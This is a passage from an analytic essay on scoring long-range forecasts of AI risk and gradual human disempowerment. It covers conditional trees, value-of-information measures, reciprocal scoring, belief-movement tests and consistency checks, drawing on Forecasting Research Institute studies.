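Multiplying the last two columns and summing the results gives an overall 7.4% probability of catastrophe. A forecaster who uses this tree also commits to revising that probability in 2030, to 13.4% if AI passes the test and to 1.4% if it fails. By contrast, Karger and colleagues drew a tree that starts with whether the Red Sox will win the World Series. That tree is useless because its later forecasts are the same on both branches.

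### The Evidence Ratio

Karger and colleagues wanted a way to compare trees before any of the questions resolve. They proposed asking several skilled forecasters for the probability of a later event X if an indicator event A happens, and again if it doesn't (A′). Then

Evidence Ratio = |mean p(X|A) − mean p(X|A′)| / (ε + ½[SD p(X|A) + SD p(X|A′)]).

SD, the standard deviation, measures how much the forecasters differ on a branch, and ε is a constant that keeps the denominator above zero. Suppose three forecasters give X a 40%, 45% and 50% chance if A happens, and a 5%, 10% and 15% chance if it doesn't. The means are 35 points apart and both standard deviations are 5 points, so the ratio is about 7. If their answers were 20%, 45% and 70% on the first branch and 0%, 10% and 20% on the second, the means would be the same but the ratio would fall to about 2.

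The ratio therefore rises with agreement, which can be misleading. If forecasters think, on average, that A would raise the probability of X from 1% to 2%, and the standard deviations are only 0.1 percentage points, the ratio is about 10, higher than for either of the 35-point gaps. Karger and colleagues recommend using the ratio mainly to compare indicators for the same question. Even then, forecasters who share a misconception will produce a high ratio.

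The formula also leaves out the probability of A. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly increase the danger of human extinction, but Karger and colleagues put its probability below 1 in 100,000, so waiting for it would be a poor way to monitor the danger. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far more likely but would barely change estimates of that danger. The researchers advise question writers to look for events between these extremes.

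### Value of information

*Value of information* (VOI) includes the probability of the indicator in the calculation. Call the distant outcome U and the indicator event C. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, use

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U)),

where

KL(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

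KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the amount by which someone who believes a expects their logarithmic score to worsen if they report b instead. VOI is therefore how much a forecaster expects their score on U to improve from learning whether C happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives U a 5% chance and C a 30% chance, and would raise the probability of U to 10% if C happened. The probabilities on the two branches have to average out to 5%, so

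P(U|not C) = (0.05 − 0.3 × 0.10) / 0.7 ≈ 2.9%.

The divergence is 0.0298 bits if C happens and 0.0082 bits if it doesn't (a bit is the unit when logarithms are in base 2). So

VOI = 0.3 × 0.0298 + 0.7 × 0.0082 ≈ 0.0147 bits.

The maximum possible VOI would come from an indicator that settled U completely. It equals the forecaster's uncertainty about U, or entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

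For a probability of 5%, the maximum is 0.286 bits. C would double the forecaster's estimate of the risk, but it scores only 5.1% of the maximum, which means it resolves about a twentieth of their uncertainty. An event with a 1% chance that would raise the estimate tenfold, to 50%, scores slightly lower, at 4.3%.

McCaslin and colleagues report VOI as a share of the maximum because raw VOI is low for people who are already nearly certain. Someone who gives U a one-in-a-million chance can't expect to learn much from any indicator, so all their raw figures would be tiny.

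The same arithmetic limits which forecasts are consistent. If P(U) is 5% and P(C) is 30%, P(U|C) can't be above 16.7%, because otherwise U and C together would be more likely than U alone. Respondents often broke this rule at first, so McCaslin and colleagues' survey prompted them to revise their answers.

### The 2024 study

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each person first gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. They then thought of events that were at least 10% likely by some earlier date, usually 2030, and would raise this probability a lot. They picked the best one, gave a new probability assuming it had happened, and repeated the process for later dates. The interviews lasted about an hour, and people whose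 ideas led to the best questions could win $1,000.

The researchers turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, though they left a few unfinished. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these answers, and judgments from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on that list. Eleven experts answered some of the same questions, with four to six people answering each. In the end, the superforecasters had rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

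Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but it wasn't statistically significant. These are some of the average scores, as shares of the maximum VOI:

| Question | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
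| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think cheap, extinction-level pathogens will be feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High spending on AI, but poor prospects for safety | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AGI that passes tests of both ability and alignment | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
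| Charity collapses, or corruption or autocracy rises sharply | 2050 | 0.26% | 0.25% |
| AI buys goods and services on its own | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The highest score among the popular questions was 0.28%, for whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence (making an AI system's goals match what people want).

The nine-fold difference is less impressive than it sounds, because popular questions on forecasting platforms are often about things people find interesting in themselves. McCaslin and colleagues say it isn't surprising that a deliberate search for informative questions did better. They had also selected most of the interview questions from a much longer list, partly using quick ratings from the same superforecasters.

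One person's answers also had a large effect on some scores. Administrative disempowerment scored 25% of the maximum for one superforecaster, who gave it a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of the extinction risk this person saw therefore came from that one event. The other seven gave the event an 18% chance on average, but on average wouldn't have changed their estimate of extinction. Without the outlier, the question's score would drop from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the average for interview questions resolving by 2030 would fall by about a third. The top score of 6.34% also depended heavily on one person.

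McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping such answers because an outlier in a group of eight may represent a real minority in a larger one. But individual answers were unstable too. In the one-minute round, every superforecaster who rated the question about deep learning revenue gave answers that implied a VOI of zero, yet that question came second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two questions had significantly different average scores.

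### What experts and superforecasters learn from the same event

The superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at about 17%. Both groups ranked administrative disempowerment first among the 2030 questions. Otherwise, superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harm, while experts also learned a lot from questions about AI's abilities and alignment.

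The same answer could even move the groups' estimates in opposite directions. If no AGI had passed the tests of ability and alignment by 2070, experts would on average multiply their estimates of the risk by 1.5, while superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this to mean that AGI probably didn't exist.

The groups also differed over when useful evidence would arrive. Experts' average score was 5.9% for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 but only 0.63% for those resolving by 2030 (p = .043). Superforecasters' averages were similar for the two periods, at 1.5% and 1.2%. So the people most worried about AI expected to learn little about it from these questions this decade. This suggests that early indicators may not settle the argument, though only a handful of experts answered each question.

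Updates are also hard to interpret. Experts considered extinction more than twice as likely with administrative disempowerment by 2030 as without it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising because such an event would suggest that AI is dangerous, but might also frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the risk. The institute replied that the sample was tiny and that such an event might not provoke much reaction. In its sister study, 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI risk worked together. The more worried group said that a series of increasingly deadly AI incidents would lower their estimates of the risk.

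A single conditional probability combines what an event reveals about the world with what the event causes. That is fine for updating a forecast, but a government can't learn from it whether preventing the event would help. The study's comparisons are also hard to interpret because all the experts surveyed were worried and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so differences between the groups could come from their views on AI or their training as forecasters.

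### Turning a slow process into cut-offs

Every node in the study needs a yes-or-no answer, which makes slow change harder to include. The interviewers asked for an event or scenario, and McCaslin and colleagues noticed that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely ones. One expert described a gradual decline, with fewer friendships, less trust in institutions and weaker democracy, but the researchers never finished writing a question about it.

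The question about administrative disempowerment shows what can happen when they did. The expert had described AI locking many people out of control over their own lives in some area of administration, for example by putting them on a blacklist. This would cause significant harm and the response would be inadequate. The finished question resolves as Yes if, by 2030, AI systems in any country do at least one of the following:

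- keep 1% of people from a substantial part of their money for a year, or freeze domestic assets worth 0.5% of GDP for a year
- stop 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, in a liberal democracy
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- restrict more than 10% of people's access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for three months
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year.

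The question no longer requires an inadequate response or tests separately for harm. If AI stopped 4% of citizens from voting, 2% of residents from travelling and 9% from using the internet, the answer would be No, although this combination is arguably worse than passing one of the cut-offs. A country might instead make social media companies use AI to estimate users' ages and lock out children. If children are more than 10% of the population, the answer might be Yes, even though elected politicians made the decision and could reverse it.

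The finished question also misses most of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about, such as politicians leaving the content of laws to AI.

Another expert imagined powerful AI systems wrecking institutions such as democracies while people failed to respond. The finished question requires an AI system to pass several tests of ability and a social institution to decline, but the AI doesn't have to cause the decline. A net shift of two million people from democratic to autocratic rule would count as decline, so a coup in one small country could be enough.

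A cut-off doesn't have to lose most of the information, however. Another measure of an indicator's value is the expected improvement in the Brier score, which equals the average squared change in the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks the share of welfare decisions made by AI in 2035 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and that the probability of some later disaster rises steadily with that share, from 0 to 10%. Learning the exact share would be worth 0.00083. Learning only whether it was above 50% would be worth 0.00063, or 75% as much. But learning only whether it was above 90% would be worth 0.00023, or 27% as much.

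A well-placed cut-off can therefore keep most of what a forecaster would learn from a trend. McCaslin and colleagues adjusted some cut-offs to avoid questions with very predictable answers. But the best cut-off depends on the forecaster's beliefs, so someone who expects slow change will want a different one from someone who expects fast change.

A cut-off can also prompt forecasters to reconsider. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends setting concrete triggers for revising forecasts. For example, if AI had substantially automated more than half of AI research, people who expect AGI to take a long time would have to revisit their assumptions. For this purpose, it matters little whether the true figure is 49% or 51%.

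### When the last question never resolves

The study's final outcome, fewer than 5,000 people left alive, is clearly defined, and the question will resolve as No if this doesn't happen by 2100. If a tree ended in gradual disempowerment instead, no discrete event would resolve its final question.

Forecasters can still calculate VOI for such a tree, because the formula uses only forecasts. This can give a false impression of precision. One forecaster might take "disempowerment" to mean that AI drafts most laws and give it a 60% chance. Another might take it to mean that people can no longer change any law, and give it 5%. Both could calculate a VOI for every indicator, but their figures would refer to different outcomes.

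The choice of ending also affects which indicators look useful. The question about charity, corruption and autocracy is one of the survey's closest to describing a gradual loss of social control, and both groups rated it among the least informative signs of extinction. It might have scored much higher in a tree that ended with people losing influence but staying alive.

One alternative is to end the tree with a measurement. Metaculus allows conditional questions in which the earlier question is yes-or-no and the later one asks for a number or a date. Forecasters give a probability distribution for each branch. The distribution for the branch that happens can be scored with the CRPS, so nobody needs to decide when a gradual change is complete.

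Suppose the final question is workers' share of national income in 2040, and the earlier question is whether most large firms will let AI approve spending without human sign-off by 2032. A forecaster gives this a 50% chance. If it happens, they think workers' share is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 50%, and if it doesn't, anything from 50% to 60%. A forecaster's expected CRPS is half the average distance between two random draws from their distribution. Before the earlier question resolves, the distribution covers 20 points and the expected score is 3.3 points. Afterwards, it covers 10 points and the expected score is 1.7. The forecaster therefore expects the answer to the earlier question to halve the penalty.

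This replaces the final cut-off with a number, but the earlier question still needs a cut-off. In Metaculus' example of an ordinary conditional pair, the condition is that Bing has at least 5% of the search engine market by March 2024. A share of 4.9% would put forecasters on the other branch, though it would be almost the same evidence about Bing's rival. Question writers could reduce this problem by using several ranges as conditions, but forecasters would then have to make more forecasts. Workers' income is also only a rough guide to their influence.

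### Expected updates and actual ones

VOI measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from an indicator, so a high VOI doesn't show that the indicator predicts anything. Someone who believes that comets bring wars will give comets a high VOI and will sincerely change their forecast whenever one appears.

McCaslin and colleagues plan a partial check. When questions start to resolve in 2030, they could ask the participants for new probabilities of extinction and compare them with those in the trees. Someone who gave a probability of 5% in 2023, and 10% if a certain event happened, should give about 10% if it has happened. If they say 6% instead, they may have misjudged how they would react, or seven years of other news may have reassured them. Also asking participants shortly before each question resolves would help separate these explanations.

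Even a perfect match would show only that people had predicted their own reactions, which might still be too strong or too weak. In the experiments in *Belief Updating*, people reacted too little to evidence when judging the present state of something hidden, but too much when revising forecasts of what would happen next.

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested indicators against actual changes in belief. For each of 293 Polymarket questions, they had eight AI models each write an indicator question that should resolve within a given 30-day period. They then calculated the divergence between the main question's average market price in the 24 hours before the indicator resolved and its average price in the 24 hours after. A single indicator gives the divergence for only one branch, such as the 0.0298 bits if C happens in the earlier example. The average over many indicators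 estimates VOI, provided that prices don't drift in a predictable direction.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Choosing moments at random gave 0.007, because prices also move for other reasons, and choosing the best moment with hindsight gave 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing, so informative indicators are hard to find even in a setting with fast feedback.

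Dai and colleagues also tested whether the indicators helped predict the outcome. They gave three other AI models the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions, and the models' average Brier score on the main questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Across the eight question-writing models, a higher VOI tended to go with better forecasts. The 2024 study lacks this kind of evidence, but collecting it requires main questions that resolve within months. McCaslin and colleagues similarly suggest trying trees on subjects where the important questions resolve sooner.

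The market method would probably undervalue indicators of slow change. One main question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. An indicator about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect scored 0.135 bits. A nearly identical one, which also required charges, scored 0.002 because the charges came four days after the arrests, when traders had already reacted. If workers' share of income fell slowly for five years, traders would adjust the price a little with every new figure. By the time the share passed a cut-off, almost all of the change in price would already have happened, and the indicator would look worthless. A fairer test would compare prices at the beginning and end of the five years, but the difference would also reflect a lot of other news.

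### Comparing models of the world

Conditional forecasts can be useful even if the final question never resolves, because they show why two people disagree. McCaslin and colleagues calculate a *value of discrimination*, which is how much an answer should reduce the disagreement between two forecasters. Suppose a sceptic gives a disaster a 1% chance and a worried expert gives it 20%. The sceptic thinks a certain warning sign has a 5% chance of appearing and would then say 15%. The expert gives the sign a 60% chance and would then say 25%. If it appears, the gap between them narrows from 19 points to 10. If it doesn't, the sceptic drops to about 0.3% and the expert to 12.5%, a gap of 12 points. Either way, they should end up closer together. (The actual measure uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of percentage points.)

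A shared set of questions may leave out someone's main reason for disagreeing. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, argues that people often build their views from different basic concepts, or "primitives". If two questions ask how governments handle different crises, someone who thinks in terms of general institutional competence will find them almost redundant, while someone who thinks about each crisis separately will want both. Molly suggests that each person build a tree and then forecast on the other's. On gradual disempowerment, a worried forecaster's tree might be mostly about competition between firms, while a sceptic's might be about whether voters can still force changes in the law. Exchanging trees would require each of them to estimate the probability of something they had been ignoring.

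The exercise can also change people's minds before anything has happened. In one of Molly's examples, someone starts with a 10% probability, works through a single related question and finds that their answers imply 13%. Molly treats such inconsistencies as useful information. Something similar may have happened to McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters. In early 2024, seven of them gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of answers to four questions, and their average probability of extinction was 0.94%, up from 0.25% the previous July. Two had roughly quadrupled their estimates and five hadn't changed theirs. The researchers couldn't tell whether the exercise or events in the intervening months caused the change.

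Earlier nodes can also provide some evidence about whose model is better. On average, the experts gave administrative disempowerment by 2030 a 37% chance and the superforecasters gave it 16%. If it happens, the experts will have given the outcome 2.3 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If it doesn't, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 1.3 times as much probability as the experts did (84% against 63%). One such result would do little to settle a disagreement between people who put the risk of extinction at 17% and 0.25%. But the ratios multiply across independent questions, so ten results that each favoured the same side by 1.3 to 1 would together favour it by about 14 to 1. The questions would need to be ones where the forecasts differ because the two groups disagree about AI, not because they read the cut-offs differently.

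## Scoring forecasters against one another and against their own revisions

Even the first question in a conditional tree can take years to resolve. A scorer can score forecasters within days by comparing their answers with other people's, or with other answers of their own. Neither comparison needs an outcome, so both can cover claims about human influence that nobody knows how to measure. But a forecaster can do well on either comparison and still be wrong.

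### Predicting the other group's median

In *reciprocal scoring*, organisers recruit people with excellent forecasting records and split them into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Everyone forecasts the same quantity, and each person's prize falls with the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median, so organisers can score the forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Suppose the question is workers' share of US output in 2060 and the other group's median is 48%. A forecast of 50% has a squared error of 2² = 4, and a forecast of 58% has a squared error of 10² = 100.

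Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, trace the idea to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a contest in which people win by choosing the faces that most others choose. Forecasters who expect the other group to research the question properly should do well by doing the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

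### When honest effort pays

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with one another can settle on a less accurate answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If all three say 0, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone.

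To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always works hard, that the others know at least one person does, and that the prize is worth the effort. They also assume that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. They conclude that Bob and Charlie will work hard too. But if Bob expects Charlie to say 0, Bob has no reason to work, because he can't win whatever he does. The median has a similar problem, because one conscientious person in a group of twelve can't move it if the other eleven say 0. Honest effort is the best strategy only for people who expect most of the other group to make an effort.

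Widely shared information can also distort the answers, even if everyone works hard. Suppose a well-known model predicts 100,000 deaths from a disease, and Carla's own research, which is equally reliable, points to 200,000. Her honest estimate is 150,000, so she expects other people's research to average about 150,000. If they split the difference between their research and the model, their median will be about 125,000, and she should say 125,000 to match it. But if they reason as she does, they will also move towards the model, so she should move further. The only stable answer is 100,000, which ignores everyone's own research.

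Karger and colleagues avoid this result in their mathematical model by assuming that forecasters start with no shared information. They also assume that forecasters care about the truth for its own sake. If Carla and everyone else cared about the truth as much as the prize, she would say about 133,000, which is closer to her honest estimate but still too low.

The practical remedy is to let members of large teams share what they find. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. A forecaster who has found the article can then assume that the other team has too. A team of twelve, the size Karger and colleagues used in their tournament, has a 28% chance of missing it.

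Two friends on opposite teams could cheat by agreeing on a number and skipping the research. Organisers can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous, using more than two, or comparing each forecast with that of a randomly chosen person on another team.

Forecasters who know the other group's opinions can also score well by repeating them. Suppose organisers asked McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters and their much more worried experts to predict each other's estimates of extinction risk. A superforecaster who knew the experts' average could win by answering 17% without believing it. The exercise could still test how well each group understands the other, but the answers would no longer be honest forecasts.

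### The 2021 experiments

Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would soon resolve. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in New York. For each quantity, people gave five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. They offered one group $100 prizes for accuracy and another $100 prizes for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third group had a lottery for the same prizes. These are the median errors on a standardised scale, where lower is better:

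| Group | People | Error of the 50th percentile | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the panel were about as accurate on the 50th percentile as those who tried to predict the outcome (p = 0.40), and clearly more accurate than the lottery group (p = 0.001). They did slightly worse on all five percentiles together (p = 0.03), but that may be partly because the measure adds up the squared distances between the percentiles and the outcome, which penalises a wide range even when the uncertainty is real. The people matching the panel typically gave wider ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two.

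The experiment is good evidence that people will work for a prize based on other forecasters' answers. But the participants were predicting the answers of an outside panel they had reason to trust, so it didn't test whether two groups scoring each other might both settle for a lazy answer.

In the second experiment, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 predicting US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They also predicted what the death tolls would be if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or packages of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 between their rankings for 2020. These rankings would have been useful to a government, although nobody could ever observe what would have happened under most of the policies.

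Some of the rankings fit later research. The forecasters expected little benefit from banning gatherings of more than 50 people, and a study of European regions found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. But they ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders. The order in the question was, however, stricter than most real ones.

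Twelve of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey afterwards said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, but put the average difference at only 15%. Seven respondents also said they had treated their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. A shared shortcut like this can lead two teams to agree even when both are wrong.

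### Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring penalises honest people who know that their view is unusual. *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, can reward them. Each person chooses one answer, k, and predicts what share of the group will choose each possible answer. In its simplest form, the score is

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of people who chose answer j, yⱼ is the share this person predicted, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. The first term rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. The second term is zero if the person's prediction is perfect and negative otherwise.

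Suppose 30% of a large group say that voters have already lost influence to AI, but everyone predicted that 20% would say so. Those who say yes score ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.41, and those who say no score ln(0.7/0.8) ≈ −0.13. Everyone also loses 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction.

The method works because people's own opinions give them some evidence about what others think. Someone who believes "yes" should therefore expect that answer to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. Answering honestly is the best strategy if the group is large, its members start from the same assumptions, and everyone else is honest. But the 30% would earn their 0.41 even if their honest answer were wrong.

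### When both groups are wrong

Groups that score each other can also share a mistake. In the COVID-19 tournament, the forecasters' pooled median for US deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and they typically gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The US had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. The teams' agreement about policies did not reveal that their death forecasts were too low.

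A more recent example, about AI, is a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked for the longest time horizon, at 80% reliability, that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, so each group would have scored very well against the other's median. But before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months left, both medians were probably too low.

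In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams may come from "shared misconceptions". They call scores based on other people's forecasts a "silver-standard", to be used alongside the gold standard of comparing forecasts with outcomes. They would trust such scores only where the scores have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict things that people can later check.

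Karger and colleagues propose asking forecasters two versions of every long-range question, one about the outcome and one about the other team's median forecast. Researchers could then measure how well the two kinds of forecast match, and whether this year's predictions of the other team's median anticipate next year's forecasts of the outcome. Karger and colleagues hypothesize that predictions of the other team's median, called reciprocal forecasts, will lose accuracy more slowly over long periods, because people who will get a score tomorrow should be more careful than people who have to wait 20 years.

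It is sensible to judge forecasts on an unresolved question by the forecasters' record on resolved ones, but only if the resolved questions resemble the unresolved one. Two groups might forecast oil prices very well and still both misunderstand how politicians use AI to write laws. Their predictions of how often officials catch errors planted in AI-written drafts would be a better check, since people who misunderstand how officials rely on AI would probably predict this badly.

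### Changing one's mind too much

A scorer can also look for mistakes in how a forecaster's probability changes over time. Rational forecasters can't predict the direction of their own next revision. If they expect to move from 60% to 70% tomorrow, they should say 70% today.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this principle into a test. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a revision from p to p′,

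movement − fall in uncertainty = (p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

On average, a rational forecaster's next probability equals the current one, so the right-hand side averages zero. Expected movement must therefore equal the expected fall in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds should usually become more certain. The equality holds between any two dates, so the question doesn't have to resolve.

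Suppose someone's forecasts are 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5. The movement is 4 × 0.2² = 0.16, and uncertainty hasn't fallen, since it is 0.25 at both the start and the end. This pattern suggests overreaction, though the news may really have pointed one way and then the other. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer has an expected movement of 0.25, so 0.16 isn't high. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of exceeding a movement of about 2.07, which would take 52 swings of 20 points.

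If the forecaster produced the same sequence on 20 unrelated questions, the evidence would be much stronger. All 40 of their revisions from 70% would be downwards, when some should have been upwards to balance the falls. The test relies on a statistical approximation that Augenblick and Rabin recommend only when total movement is at least 3, and here it would be 3.2. Twenty people producing the sequence on a single question would be weaker evidence, because they might all have reacted to the same news.

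Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty when they included the final outcomes, and 32% greater when they didn't. People with a lot of excess movement in the first half of a year tended to have a lot in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of forecasts. The test therefore seems to detect a lasting habit.

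Forecasters may be especially prone to overreact when they track gradual change, because it produces a steady supply of small news. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. Someone tracking human influence might revise their forecast too much after each new survey, then too little when a government hands a major power to AI.

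The test has little power when probabilities are small. Someone who alternates between 10% and 12% adds only 0.0004 to total movement with each revision, and would need 7,500 revisions to reach 3. The test also can't show whether a series of expected values is rational unless forecasters say how uncertain they are, because any such series could be reasonable if extreme outcomes are possible. For example, the changes in the AI 2027 authors' median dates can't be tested without the range around each date.

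A forecaster who ignores all the news and says 50% forever will pass the test. If organisers gave prizes for passing, forecasters could win by sticking to their old numbers, so the test is more useful for finding overreaction than for choosing a winner.

### Contradictions between forecasts

Forecasts that a person makes on the same day can contradict one another. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) looks for such contradictions in AI models' answers that are too hard for people to verify. If two answers can't both be right, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

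Claims about trends allow many consistency checks. The probability that AI will assist with at least 30% of work hours in 2035 can't be higher than the probability that it will assist with at least 20%. In a conditional tree, the conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each branch, must average to the overall probability.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and Sudhir, 2024) measures the size of a contradiction by how much money a trader could make from it. In the paper's example, an AI model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 presidential election. A trader could sell the model two 60-cent tickets, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, for a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents.

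Paleka and Sudhir built a system that generates related questions, collects a model's forecasts and calculates these profits. More consistent models tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved, which is the kind of link with outcomes that Karger and colleagues require. But this evidence comes from AI models on questions that have already resolved. Paleka and Sudhir have also released a set of questions that resolves in 2028, which will allow a test of the link over a longer period.

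Consistent forecasts can also be completely wrong, and consistency is easy to fake because a forecaster who knows the rules can work out the last answer from the others. Organisers could make faking harder by asking related questions weeks apart, although real news in the meantime might then explain some of the differences between answers.

### Asking the same panel again

LEAP, the expert panel that forecast AI's share of work hours, makes it possible to use several of these methods on the same people. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists gave a probability for each level. In spring 2026 the institute repeated the question, and in June it reported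 how the answers had changed among people who took part both times:

| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Because the same people forecast both times, the changes can't come from new members joining the panel. The revisions also allow a delayed version of reciprocal scoring. The experts' 2025 average was only 0.03 below the superforecasters' 2026 average, while the superforecasters' earlier average was 0.39 below it. This counts in the experts' favour if the superforecasters became better informed in those nine months, but not if both groups were caught up in the same excitement about AI.

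A single upward revision can be rational, since the news about AI may have been more dramatic than people expected. But if the averages also rose in the next three or four rounds, panellists would probably be reacting too slowly, because they could have predicted the direction of their own revisions.

Individual panellists changed their forecasts more than the averages suggest. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast and 11% lowered it by more than one level, so the average squared movement was at least 0.26. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for a forecast of a number, expected squared movement equals the expected fall in variance. The average variance of the panellists' forecasts should therefore have fallen by roughly 0.26 or more.

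The institute could check this from the individual answers, but not from the averages, which mix each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that each accounts for about half of the variation in experts' forecasts. If the variance fell by much less than 0.26, panellists may have overreacted, or some may have forgotten what they said in 2025 and given a slightly random answer. The result would be much more convincing if the institute repeated many unrelated questions.

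The panel can also resolve a question that has no natural cut-off. In 2026 the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence, as defined in detail in the question, exists. The median expert said 80% and, if a majority does agree, gave 2050 as the median year. The same approach could resolve a question about whether people have lost control of their institutions.

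Readers can easily misread such questions by taking a forecast that 30% of panellists will choose an answer as a 30% probability that the answer is true. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised the post and its report after readers found an error involving a question framed this way. The panel is a three-year project, so a question that runs until 2100 will almost certainly need a different panel to settle it. Forecasters would then have to predict who will be on that panel as well as what AI will do.

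## Does breaking a question into parts lose what matters?

Most ways of scoring a gradual change involve *decomposition*, which means replacing one large question with several smaller ones that will each resolve. Margaret Levi's objection to Tetlock's clusters was that the small questions might not add up to the large one. A fuller version of her objection has four premises:

1. A claim such as gradual disempowerment is about how changes relate to and reinforce one another.
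2. Small questions resolve separately, and by their exact wording.
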